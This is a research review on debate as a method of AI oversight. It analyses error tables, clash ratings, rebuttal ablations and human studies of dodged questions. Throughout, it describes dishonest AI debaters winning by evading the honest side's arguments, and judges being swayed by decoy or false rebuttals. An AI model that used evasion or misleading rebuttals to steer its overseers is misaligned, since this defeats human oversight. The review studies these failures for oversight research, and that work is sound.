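
| What went wrong | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
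| Honest debater didn't use important evidence when needed | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest debater played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| **Honest debater didn't respond to the other debater** | **21%** | **0%** |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The question or its official answer was faulty | 13% | 4% |
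| Judge went by superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Judge stopped straight after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Honest debater said something false and got caught | 8% | 4% |
| The question turned on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| The exchange was hard to follow | 4% | 4% |
| The right answer took large inferences beyond the text | 4% | 8% |
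| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

The table records a failure to answer the opponent in five debates. In eleven, the honest debater left out evidence that would have helped. These are different failures, since a debater can answer the opponent's argument and still leave out the quotation that would refute it. Both lower *d*, the chance that a reply addresses the flaw in a bad argument. Poor use of evidence seems to have done more damage, though that may be peculiar to debates about a hidden text, where much depends on choosing the right passage.

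In a third of the mistakes, the judge stopped either after one round or right after changing sides, so neither debater could refute the judge's final reasoning. The six debates that ended after one round were in effect double consultancies, because the debaters had seen nothing to reply to. The mistakes in those six don't show how well the debaters would have answered each other.

The table has a label for the honest debater failing to respond, but none for the dishonest debater doing the same. Yet the dishonest debater won every wrongly judged debate, and may have won by dodging the honest debater's arguments. That failure is more worrying for supervising AI, because the judge rewards the evasion.

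It also leaves out the 130 debates with a right verdict. One transcript that Michael and colleagues published shows how much this can omit. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A said, correctly, that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. Debater B said he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

1. A quoted a passage in which the arrested Cubans complain that a fat little Russian has framed them. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."
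2. A objected that B had only proved that the sale took place, which the question already assumed. A added that B had no evidence linking the Cubans to the Americans. B said that an ambulance A had mentioned seemed irrelevant, and gave more quotations about the sale.
3. A pointed out that B's conversation took place before Pashkov betrayed the Cubans, and quoted him planting their invoice in a stolen car. B supplied a longer extract that the judge had asked for.

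The judge gave A's answer 99%, remarking correctly that B hadn't contested any of A's evidence. B never dealt with the claim that Pashkov framed the Cubans. A's objection about the sale fairly undercuts some of B's evidence, but A also ignored evidence, claiming that nothing linked the Cubans to the Americans despite the quotation about disturbances near the United States. Neither lapse appears in the error table, because the judge chose the right answer. The researchers selected this transcript because it was interesting, so it can't show how common such lapses are.

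Judges also rated how well each debater clashed with the other's arguments, from 1 ("no clash") to 5 ("addressed all arguments"). The human debaters averaged 2.5, which is low for competitive debaters. A low score doesn't necessarily mean bad debating, since refuting one decisive point can be enough. The judges also gave these ratings just after learning the right answer, which may have affected them.

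### GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo as debaters

Michael and colleagues ran another 87 debates in 2023 with GPT-4 on both sides. Judges were right in 78% of these debates and 80% of the time when GPT-4 argued alone as a consultant, so having an opponent made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

GPT-4's average clash rating was only 1.6. If judges gave whole numbers, at least 40% of the ratings must have been 1 ("no clash"), since every other rating was at least a full point higher. That minimum falls to 35% if the researchers rounded the average down from 1.65. Some of these debates may have ended after the opening statements, before either side could reply, but the low average is still the clearest sign in either study that debaters often talked past each other.

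The instructions may have contributed, since they told GPT-4 to take any chance to point out flaws in the opponent's argument but also said that debaters could ignore objections. They told it twice not to reuse a quotation, yet 35% of the material it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for the human debaters. GPT-4 evidently didn't follow its instructions reliably, so a stricter rule about answering objections might not have helped much.

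Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another copy of the model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. Both debaters wrote at the same time in every round, so each could answer only what the other had said in earlier rounds, and neither could answer the other's final speech. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

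The researchers read the transcripts behind every wrong verdict, along with the judges' explanations. For debates, the percentages fit 57 wrong verdicts out of about 490. The most common causes were these:

| What went wrong | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| Debater with the right answer chose poor quotations | 67% |
| **Debater with the right answer didn't respond adequately to the opponent** | **26%** |
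| Quotations couldn't easily show that the right answer was right | 26% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The right answer took large inferences beyond the text | 14% |
| The debate was hard to follow | 9% |

Here too, poor evidence was more than twice as common as failing to answer. The 26% is about 15 verdicts, and because several judges considered each question, a single unresponsive debater could account for more than one verdict. The label is also slightly broader than the earlier study's, because a debater who replies badly hasn't responded "adequately".

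#### Letting judges ask questions

Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from the judge. In the interactive version, the judge could comment after each round, ask for clarification or press one of the debaters. Human judges were exactly as accurate without questions as with them, even though questions ought to help with evasion by letting judges demand an answer when they notice an unanswered argument. AI judges did somewhat worse when another model asked questions during the debate.

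One possible reason is that the debaters answered the questions with poor quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story can ask for evidence, but can't tell the debater which passage to look for. The judges may also have asked about the wrong things. Ignored questions seem a weaker explanation, because the researchers blamed an unanswered question for only 5% of the wrong verdicts. Judges could ask questions in only about half the debates, so the share among those was probably nearer 10%.

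The researchers also tried a prompt that encouraged more conflict between the debaters. Without judge questions, human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in every version of the experiment with GPT-4 models. Each version used different questions, so this comparison could easily miss a small benefit.

### Repetition in debates between 2026 models

Repetition looks like a convenient sign that debaters are talking past each other, because a debater who keeps restating their own case isn't answering the other side's. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) measured repetition in debates between GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The models debated in six languages, using 71 motions from university debating championships. Each debate had eight short turns, from opening statements through rebuttals and cross-examination to closing statements.

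Another model split each turn into at most four arguments. A program then turned the claim in each argument into a list of numbers representing its meaning, called an embedding, and looked for the most similar claim made earlier by either side. If *z<sub>a</sub>* is the embedding of argument *a*, its score is

$$r(a)=\max_{b\ \text{earlier than}\ a}\cos(z_a,z_b),$$

where the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. GPT-5.5 said in one debate that the quality of art can be *assessed* objectively, and two turns later DeepSeek said that it can be *evaluated* objectively. That pair scored 0.997.

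But rebutting a claim usually means mentioning it, which also raises the similarity score. Lai had a model classify 200 pairs from the most similar tenth of English and Chinese arguments. It labelled the later argument a rebuttal in 35% of pairs, a refinement in 36.5% and a redundant restatement in only 28.5%.

The two languages show how misleading the score can be. About 13.7% of Chinese arguments were in the most similar tenth, compared with 6.3% of English ones, so the Chinese debates look more repetitive. In that group, however, restatements made up 17% of the Chinese pairs and 40% of the English ones. Multiplying the shares gives the following:

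| Share of all arguments in that language | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Highly similar restatements | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Highly similar rebuttals | 1.8% | 5.8% |

By these labels, the Chinese debates had about three times as much close rebuttal as the English ones and no more close restatement. A single model assigned the labels, and they cover only 100 pairs per language, so the exact figures are uncertain.

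Human annotators found more repetition than this, because they also looked at pairs outside the most similar tenth. They judged that the later argument substantively repeated the earlier one in about 21% of English pairs and 17% of Chinese pairs, after weighting to represent the debates as a whole. Some of that overlap is useful. In one Chinese debate, annotators marked an argument about the risks of specialised investment funds as a partial repetition, although it used the earlier argument against the side that had made it.

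Lai measured responsiveness most directly by having another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, grade whole debates from 1 to 10 for engagement, meaning whether speakers addressed the other side and the points still in dispute. When Lai told the debaters to add something new in each turn, their arguments became less similar to earlier ones, by about the same amount in English and Chinese. Engagement rose by 0.7 points in English but only 0.1 in Chinese, too little to distinguish from no change. Cutting repetition therefore doesn't reliably make debaters more responsive. Since each grade covers eight turns by four models, it doesn't show which replies failed to address the other side.

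### Changing an answer and answering an argument

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, name speaking past one another as a way debate can fail. They tested models on logic puzzles in which each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Rachel might say, for example, that she and Violet have the same role. Working in teams of three or four, each model proposed a solution, discussed the characters one at a time with its team, and could revise its answer about a character after each discussion.

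Models that started in a majority with the right answer kept it through those revisions more than 97% of the time. Among those that started in a majority with the wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 3.6% of the time in one team. These low figures could mean that the models ignored a teammate's good argument, or that the whole team started with the same mistake and there was no good argument to ignore. A model can also switch to the right answer just because others hold it.

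To get closer to the reasoning, Wu and colleagues had another model rate the soundness of each argument. Models that followed sound arguments, their own or a teammate's, were right over 90% of the time, and most of those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. This is some evidence about whether models take in good arguments, but it still relies on their final answers. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't look closely at how the models respond to counterarguments. Most of the debaters were small, cheap models from 2025.

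Qian studied more recent models in September 2026, and separated what they say about a disagreement from what they do about it. Committees of two or three discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys, with no judge and no right answer. Some committees consisted of copies of one model, others of related models or models from different developers. Before each reply, a model received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to stress-test positions, or no instruction about tone. Qian then examined the debates in five layers:

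| Layer | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | How far a model says it agrees with the message it is answering | "Strongly agree" in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
| B | How far the text of the reply agrees, according to an outside model | Matches the model's own label in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C | Whether a model switches to another survey option after a turn | It does in 4.1–5.2% of comparisons |
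| D | How strongly a model supports its option and its earlier reasons | Support for the option barely moves, but support for the reasons can weaken |
| E | Whether a model's last option differs from its first | It is the same in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

None of the layers measures whether a reply addresses the argument it responds to. Layers A and B measure agreement, and Layers C and E measure changes of mind. A model can express strong disagreement while changing the subject. Since an instruction about tone changes stated agreement so much, a supervisor shouldn't treat disagreement as a sign that a debater has found a flaw.

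Layer D includes a test that comes closer to measuring engagement. A model rated its own earlier position after reading the other member's argument, and again after reading neutral filler of about the same length. When both sides had reported mild disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. The rating from Inkling, a Thinking Machines model, rarely changed. So Qwen was sensitive to the argument, even though its chosen option hardly ever changed. The test doesn't show whether Qwen's next reply addressed the argument, or whether a different argument on the same subject would have had the same effect.

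Counting changed answers can miss a lot of engagement, as one of Qian's examples shows. GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl, but Terra still attacked two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its position. These are responsive premise attacks followed by honest concessions, but both models kept their original answers, so Layers C and E record no change.

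The finding that over 90% of options stay the same is a reason to doubt that models will settle disagreements through discussion. It isn't evidence that debaters in oversight experiments talk past each other, because they can't change their assigned answers.

### Bounds on the rate

None of these five studies reports what share of replies in oversight debates are unresponsive, but the error tables and clash ratings give some bounds for whole debates. In the human debates, at least five of the 154 honest debaters (3%) failed to respond. The number could be as high as 135 (88%), since all 130 honest debaters who won could in principle have failed too.

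A tighter maximum is possible if we assume that honest debaters who don't respond are more likely to lose. Failures to respond should then be more common among wrong verdicts than among right ones, so the overall failure rate would be no higher than the rate among wrong verdicts.

| Debaters and measure | Minimum | Maximum | Maximum if unresponsive debaters lose more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, honest side (share of debates) | 3% | 88% | 21% |
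| GPT-4-Turbo, honest side (share of verdicts) | 3% | 91% | 26% |
| People, both sides (share of ratings that were "no clash") | 0% | 64% | – |
| GPT-4, both sides (share of ratings that were "no clash") | 35% | 86% | – |

The figures in the last column are uncertain. Only 24 human debates were judged wrongly, so the observed 21% is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 40%. The assumption could also be false, because an honest debater with a decisive quotation may win without answering anything.

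The minimum of 35% for GPT-4 is consistent with the much lower range for GPT-4-Turbo. The ratings include dishonest debaters, who may have more to avoid, and possibly debates that ended before anyone could reply. GPT-4-Turbo was also newer, and another copy of it picked the best of 16 attempts at each speech.

The studies put almost no upper limit on how often individual replies fail to answer the other side, because a debater who answers one argument and ignores the rest can avoid being labeled unresponsive. To measure that rate, researchers would have to label every reply from both sides, including those in debates with the right verdict. Michael and colleagues released a dataset of their human debates, which average 2.7 rounds and contain roughly 520 replies after the opening statements. That is less than a quarter of the number of classroom exchanges that Demszky and colleagues had experts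 rate. Labeling these replies would give a rate for skilled people, but a rate for current AI debaters would require new transcripts.

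## Whether rebuttals improve the judge's verdict

Removing the later rebuttals from a debate has usually made AI judges only slightly less accurate, if at all. In some experiments, the first criticism of a proposed answer improved the judge's verdicts a lot, and further exchanges added almost nothing.

### Removing rebuttals and nothing else

Researchers can measure how much rebuttals help by running debates with and without them and comparing the judge's accuracy. The difference shows the effect of rebuttals only if nothing else changes, which is hard to arrange. A second speech usually contains new evidence as well as criticism, so ending the debate after the opening statements removes both. Double consultancy avoids this problem by keeping the second speech and removing only the replies.

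Debaters may also write more careful openings if they expect a rebuttal. If researchers delete the rebuttals from finished transcripts, the judge still benefits from those openings, so the comparison misses this effect.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same when rebuttals change many verdicts, for example if they correct ten wrong verdicts and make ten correct ones wrong. Researchers should therefore report how many verdicts changed as well as the overall accuracy.

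### From 68% to 77%

The most detailed comparison comes from Arnesen and colleagues, who trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, to debate questions about stories hidden from the judge. The model first learned from transcripts of debates between people and debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. It then debated itself on 1,252 questions. On each of its turns, the debater in training wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. A version's score *C* was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer, averaged over the continuations from that version.

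Training pushed the model towards preferring version 1 over version 2 with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(C_1-C_2)}}.$$

If the judge was 80% confident after one version and 60% after the other, the target was a preference of about 80% for the first. The formula doesn't directly reward truth or responsiveness, so a debater learns to refute its opponent only if refutation raises the judge's confidence.

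The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on 1,611 transcripts paired with human judges' verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although half the consultants defended a wrong answer.

In each debate, the two sides wrote their openings without seeing each other's, then wrote one more speech each. The second speech was their only chance to reply. Arnesen and colleagues tested the judge on 433 new questions, with speakers from several stages of training:

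| Method | Accuracy | Easier questions | Harder questions | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% | The judge hears a case for each answer, separately |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% | The judge reads both cases together |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% | The speakers can reply, and have had different training |

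The easier questions are the 66% on which the debater model, before self-play, chose the right answer when asked to pick a side to defend.

Of the nine points between single consultancy and debate, the first four come from hearing a case for each answer, which makes up for a judge who is too trusting and lets the answer with better evidence win. Reading the cases together adds another three points, presumably because the judge can compare the evidence directly. So seven of the nine points don't require either speaker to see the other's arguments.

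The last step, from double consultancy to debate, is also smaller than it looks. Combining the easier and harder questions in the right proportions gives 75.3% for double consultancy and 76.8% for debate, a difference of about 1.5 points. Around 1.3 of those points come from the harder third of the questions. This pattern would be expected if rebuttals matter most when the openings leave the answer in doubt, but better openings could also produce it.

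Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for debates with only one speech per side. The judge was just as accurate as in the two-turn debates, so the second speech made no measurable difference, even though it let debaters both rebut their opponent and present more evidence.

### How training could explain the last two points

The debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had trained alone, which changed how they used evidence. By the end of self-play, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this varied so much that the drop was barely significant. The consultants also became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in the final consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

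This makes sense, because an unsupported claim looks worse next to a speech full of quotations. A lone consultant doesn't face that comparison and can learn to win with confident assertions. The consultants' methods also seem to have depended more on the particular judge. Debaters' success with the trained judge correlated at 0.98 with their success with an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants.

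So in the two-turn experiment, a judge who moved from double consultancy to debate gained both replies and, probably, better evidence. The one-turn models make it possible to separate the two, because with one speech per side the judge reads two cases and no replies in either format. Debate and double consultancy then differ only in how the speakers were trained.

At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. In the second half, it was more accurate with every saved version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants, and the difference was statistically significant except against the final consultants. Training the debaters against an opponent therefore helped the judge even though nobody could rebut anything. This effect could explain all of the last step from 75% to 77%, but rebuttal may also have contributed.

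The judge's training may also have favoured debate. It used debates and single consultancies, so a transcript with two consultants who did not respond to each other was probably unfamiliar to the judge.

A fairer test would use the trained debaters in both conditions and change only whether each debater sees the opponent's opening, or just its own, before writing its second speech. The speakers, openings and judge would stay the same. The debaters would need a little practice at writing a second speech without seeing the opponent's opening, so that the task wasn't new to them.

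### Bad rebuttals or a bad judge

Arnesen and colleagues offer two explanations for the small difference between debate and double consultancy. The debaters may not have meaningfully refuted each other, or the judge may not have benefited from refutations. They found passages that looked like refutation but little evidence that these affected the verdict.

The two explanations call for different remedies, better debaters in one case and a better judge in the other.

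An experiment could separate them by controlling the quality of the reply. Researchers would collect pairs of opening speeches in which the case for the wrong answer has a known flaw. They would keep the openings fixed and change only the honest debater's second speech, using four versions of equal length:

- **Restatement:** the debater repeats its own case.
- **Model's reply:** the debater writes its usual rebuttal.
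- **Expert refutation:** someone who has read the story exposes the flaw.
- **Decoy:** an equally fluent speech attacks a harmless detail.

If exposing the flaw takes a new quotation, all four versions should include it. Otherwise the expert's version might win just by supplying evidence. The restatement then shows how accurate the judge is without any reply, and the other versions can be compared with it:

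| Change in accuracy compared with restatement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the expert refutation helps | The debaters fail to refute |
| No version helps | The judge doesn't benefit from refutation |
| The expert refutation and the decoy help equally | The judge rewards anything that sounds like a rebuttal |
| The expert refutation and the model's reply help, but the decoy doesn't | Honest rebuttals work, so something else must cancel their benefit in full debates |

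An obvious possible explanation for the last case is that the dishonest debater also gets to reply. To check this, researchers could keep the honest debater's speeches fixed and vary the dishonest debater's reply in the same way. If false rebuttals lower the judge's accuracy about as much as true ones raise it, rebuttals would have no overall effect in a full debate, even though the judge paid close attention to every reply.

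The experiment would need about 150 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if expert refutations raise accuracy by ten points and change one verdict in five. It would need about 2,000 questions to have the same chance of detecting a two-point effect that changes one verdict in ten. With 433 questions, even a careful version of the original comparison could easily miss the smaller effect.

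### Longer debates and the last word

In earlier studies, Parrish and colleagues varied the length of the debate instead. They first tested one written argument per side. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) then added a second turn in which each side could respond. Neither version significantly improved human judges' accuracy.

These results are weaker evidence about rebuttal than they seem. The studies tested whether debate helps a judge at all, and when a method doesn't work, removing one part of it can't show how much that part helps. The judges could also read some of the story themselves for a limited time, so they depended less on the debaters. Michael and colleagues did find that debates between people helped judges, and they credited this partly to hiding the whole story from the judges and partly to letting them ask questions and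 decide when to stop.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared one-turn and three-turn debates with language models as judges. The debaters spoke simultaneously by default, so the one-turn debates contained no replies. The extra turns made no significant difference, and Khan and colleagues had found the same in debates about stories the judge couldn't read. But the debaters hadn't been trained to debate, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that training might teach them to use later rounds to attack the opponent's claims.

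They also tried letting Bob read Alice's current argument before he spoke. This let him answer her final argument, though she couldn't answer his. Accuracy again didn't change significantly, and they concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

But accuracy is a poor way to detect an advantage from speaking last. In these debates, the right answer was randomly assigned to Alice or Bob. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time whoever defends the right answer, and having the last word then makes Bob ten percentage points more likely to win. Accuracy would rise to 85% when Bob is right and fall to 65% when Alice is, so the average would still be 75% even though the last word had changed many verdicts. Bob's win rate would reveal the effect. Carro and colleagues had both debaters speak at the same time because of earlier evidence that judges favour the second speaker.

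### One criticism of one answer

In a *proposer–critic* debate, one model writes a solution and another reads it before commenting, so the critic's opening is already a reply. If researchers remove the "rebuttals" from such a debate, that first reply remains, whereas removing the second turn from the simultaneous debates above removes every reply.

Elasky and colleagues tested this format on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed solution, and the critic was free to agree with the solution. They compared this format with a consultancy, in which only the proposer argued.

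| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | +1.4 (not significant) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 (not significant) | 53% |

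In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while their rate of rejecting right ones stayed about the same. A judge who had only become more suspicious would have rejected more of both, so suspicion probably isn't the main reason for the gains. Suspicion alone can raise the measure used here, which is F1 averaged over correct and incorrect solutions. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who guesses at random but says "correct" 90% of the time scores about 0.40, while one who flips a coin scores 0.50.

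In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was hardly better, or slightly worse, at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that had seen only the solution. The judges in these pairings also checked less when there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed under consultancy, but in only 31% of those with a critic. It tended to summarise the critic's disagreement instead of testing it.

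Debate worked only when the critic knew something the judge didn't. Being better at recognising a right solution than at producing one wasn't enough, because this was true of every debater model, including those in the two pairings where debate failed.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also give a simpler account in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, where debate helps only if the judge has a minimum level of capability. That capability can't just be the share of problems the judge could solve alone, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles and benefited from debate, whereas Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and didn't. A threshold in general ability would fit the results, but so would the critic's advantage.

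#### What the later speeches added

Elasky and colleagues then removed everything after the openings. In the three successful pairings, the judge's scores barely changed, and between 94% and 99% of individual verdicts stayed the same. This rules out many helpful and harmful rebuttals cancelling each other out. If 6% of verdicts changed and accuracy stayed level, rebuttals corrected at most about 3% of verdicts and made about 3% wrong.

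The first criticism clearly helped the judges, but it is less clear why. Judges who saw it scored within three points of the critic, as they would have if they had simply copied its verdict. The high rates of checking suggest that they did more than copy. Showing another group of judges only the words "I disagree" would reveal how much the argument helps beyond the critic's verdict alone.

With a critic, the judge also hears some opposition, which a consultancy lacks. Arnesen and colleagues' judge gained seven points from hearing the other side before any replies. Researchers could test whether the criticism has to address the proposed solution by showing the judge a criticism of a *different* wrong solution to the same problem. If that helps as much, the gain doesn't come from responsiveness.

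#### When the critic has to attack

A rebuttal has little to correct when the critic is allowed to agree with the proposer. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions and seldom invented objections to right ones. A rebuttal is more likely to matter if the critic has to attack every solution, including correct ones.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used such a critic in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was right. The researchers then picked the highest-rated solution from samples of up to 20 solutions and checked whether it was right. This imitates training, which also favours whatever the judge rates highly.

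The outcome measured here is the accuracy of the chosen solutions, which can improve even if the judge's verdicts don't. Suppose half the solutions are right, and the judge gives every right one a 90% chance of being right and every wrong one a 70% chance. It accepts them all, so only half its verdicts are correct. Yet the highest-rated solution in a sample is always right if the sample contains a right one.

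Without a critic, relying more heavily on the judge's ratings to select solutions to ten programming problems made the selected solutions less accurate, because the judge gave high ratings to solutions whose mistakes it couldn't detect. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On both tasks, the full exchange did better than giving the proposer a similar amount of extra thinking.

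Rebuttals made the judge's verdicts worse on proofs written in the formal language Lean. The proposer won more often while its accuracy fell, so the judge seems to have dismissed valid criticisms because of the rebuttals. A judge who can't run the proof-checker has to trust the proposer's claim that a particular command works.

The main analysis covered only 28 problems, chosen because Sonnet usually failed them, though 30 random problems gave broadly similar results. Picking the most persuasive criticism or rebuttal instead of an ordinary one made almost no overall difference. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' training experiments, an extra rebuttal also helped only when the judge had been weakened.

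In one of Arcadia Alignment's examples, a criticism succeeds for partly wrong reasons. A program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network with *N* arms of length *M*, starting from the centre. It used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length 1. One critic also calculated 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critic calculated 4 and said this refuted the formula, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

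The correct value is 5. The first move reaches one end. If reaching the other end takes *x* more moves on average, then *x* = 2 + *x*/2, because after two moves the walker has either arrived or returned to where it was. So *x* is 4, and the total is 5. The second critic picked an input that proves the program wrong, but its own arithmetic was also wrong. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, which is fair as a measure of the verdict but is poor evidence that the judge checked the refutation.

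### Whether reading tasks hide the value of rebuttal

Stories are a convenient subject for debate experiments, but rebuttals may add little in debates about them. If one passage settles the question, the honest debater can quote it in the opening and has little to add later. Arnesen and colleagues' results on easier questions are consistent with this. Debate was only 0.3 points better than double consultancy on those questions, but 3.7 points better on harder ones.

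The judge also has trouble checking rebuttals about a hidden story. But on a programming problem, a critic can name an input that makes the program fail, and a capable judge can work through that input. This may partly explain why criticism helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

In reading tasks, later rounds can also seem more useful as rebuttal than they are, because debaters can reveal more of the story in each speech. It is therefore surprising that Arnesen and colleagues found no benefit from a second speech.

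Long exchanges haven't generally been useful on other subjects either. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues included mathematics, logic and science questions with no hidden text, and saw no significant effect of extra turns. Elasky and colleagues' judges could see everything and gained nothing after the critic's first statement. Reading tasks therefore probably understate the value of a first criticism that judges can check, but there is much less reason to think they greatly understate the value of continued argument.

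Programming problems and grid puzzles have a similar limitation, though, because one failed input or one wrong square can refute a solution, just as one quotation can settle a question about a story. Rebuttal should matter more when the case for each answer is long, every objection has a plausible reply, and the judge has to follow several steps to see which side is right. Disputes about the design of an experiment or the safety of a plan are often like this, but they rarely have a known answer, so it is hard to tell whether the judge was right.

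## Whether human judges notice an evasive reply

People often fail to notice when a speaker answers the wrong question. In experiments with a mock political debate, about half the listeners couldn't pick out the question a candidate had been asked when he answered a similar one instead. Keeping the question on screen mostly solved this, and debate judges can reread the transcript. Straw men are harder to catch. Even readers who could see both speakers' words mentioned the distortion less than half the time.

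### Answering a similar question

The main evidence on dodged questions comes from *The Artful Dodger* (2011) by Rogers and Norton, who ran four experiments with 1,139 people in total. Participants watched or heard two politicians debate. The second politician always gave the same answer about universal health care, but some participants heard him asked about health care and others about illegal drug use. Afterwards, they tried to identify the topic of his question, choosing from education, health care, drugs and the War on Terror.

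| Share who picked the right question | Question about health care (answered) | Question about drugs (dodged) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, video, no special instructions | 88% | 39% |
| Experiment 1, told to notice whether they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| Experiment 1, told to check whether the speakers answered | about 89% | 69% |
| Experiment 2, audio | 82% | 54% |
| Experiment 3, video | 84% | 67% |
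| Experiment 4, video | 85% | 39% |
| Experiment 4, video with the question on screen | 95% | 88% |

About 51% of the 293 people who heard the dodge without special instructions or text on the screen picked the right question. The rate varied from 39% to 67% across the four groups, even though three of them watched the same clip, so the exact figure is uncertain. Most people who got it wrong thought the question had been about health care.

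The answer was clear. When 48 other people read it as text, 94% matched it to the question about health care. Rogers and Norton think listeners miss dodges because they are busy deciding whether they like the speaker. Their evidence is that listeners told to do this scored about as badly as those with no instructions. But with around 50 people in each group, the gap between 25% and 39% could easily be real. The benefit of telling people to look for dodges is clearer, although 31% of them still picked the wrong question.

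Displaying the text of the question had the largest effect, raising the share of people who picked the right question from 39% to 88%. The correlation between seeing the text and picking correctly was 0.50, which is large for such a simple change.

However, this measures memory, and a listener can remember a question without noticing that the speaker didn't answer it. The second experiment suggests that many listeners did just that. Participants also rated how honest, capable, likeable and trustworthy the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 6. He averaged 3.46 when he answered the question and 3.28 when he dodged the one about drugs, but the difference was not reliable. If the people who remembered the question had noticed the dodge, they should have rated him lower than those who forgot it, but the correlation between remembering the question and the rating was close to zero (0.08). They may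 have thought that talking about health care was a reasonable way to answer a question about drugs.

A third group heard him give the same answer to a question about the War on Terror. In this group, 70% remembered the question, and his average rating fell to 2.75. Those who remembered the question rated him much lower than those who didn't (a correlation of −0.49). So people object to a dodge if it is blatant enough. Rogers and Norton report no ratings from the experiment that displayed the question, so its 88% figure doesn't show that viewers rated him lower for the dodge.

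Fluency also affected the ratings. In the third experiment, some participants saw the speaker answer the right question in the same words, but with pauses and "um"s. They rated him 2.78 on average, lower than the fluent dodger's 3.24. A transcript of an AI debate has no such hesitations, but a judge may also rate a debater lower for admitting to being unsure.

### Suspicion and accusations

Other research has found that people do trust a speaker less for dodging. *Politicians* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which David Clementson of Ohio State University filmed an actor playing a politician in a news interview. A group of 200 students and another of 200 older Americans both trusted the politician less in versions where he changed the subject or replied "no comment" to one of the questions. This result probably differs from Rogers and Norton's because the dodges were more obvious,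 as when the politician said "no comment" instead of pretending to answer.

From further statistical analysis, Clementson thinks that noticing a dodge makes people distrust the speaker and that distrust may also help people notice dodges. Committed Republicans and Democrats spotted changes of subject more often than people without a party, even though the politician had no obvious party. Strong Republicans were less likely to notice an outright refusal to answer, so political commitment doesn't always make people more alert. A debate judge who already favours one answer might likewise be more suspicious of the other side's replies.

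An opponent can point out a dodge, but the accusation may be false. Clementson also analysed US presidential debates from 1996 to 2012, and Ohio State News reports in *No, presidential candidates don't usually dodge tough questions* that candidates accused of evasion had strayed off topic only 35% of the time. Scientific American concludes from the same analysis that most of these accusations were unfair. That may be too generous to the candidates, because a candidate can stay on topic throughout and still not answer. Every accused candidate had at least mentioned the topic, so a judge who checks only for that would have flagged none of them.

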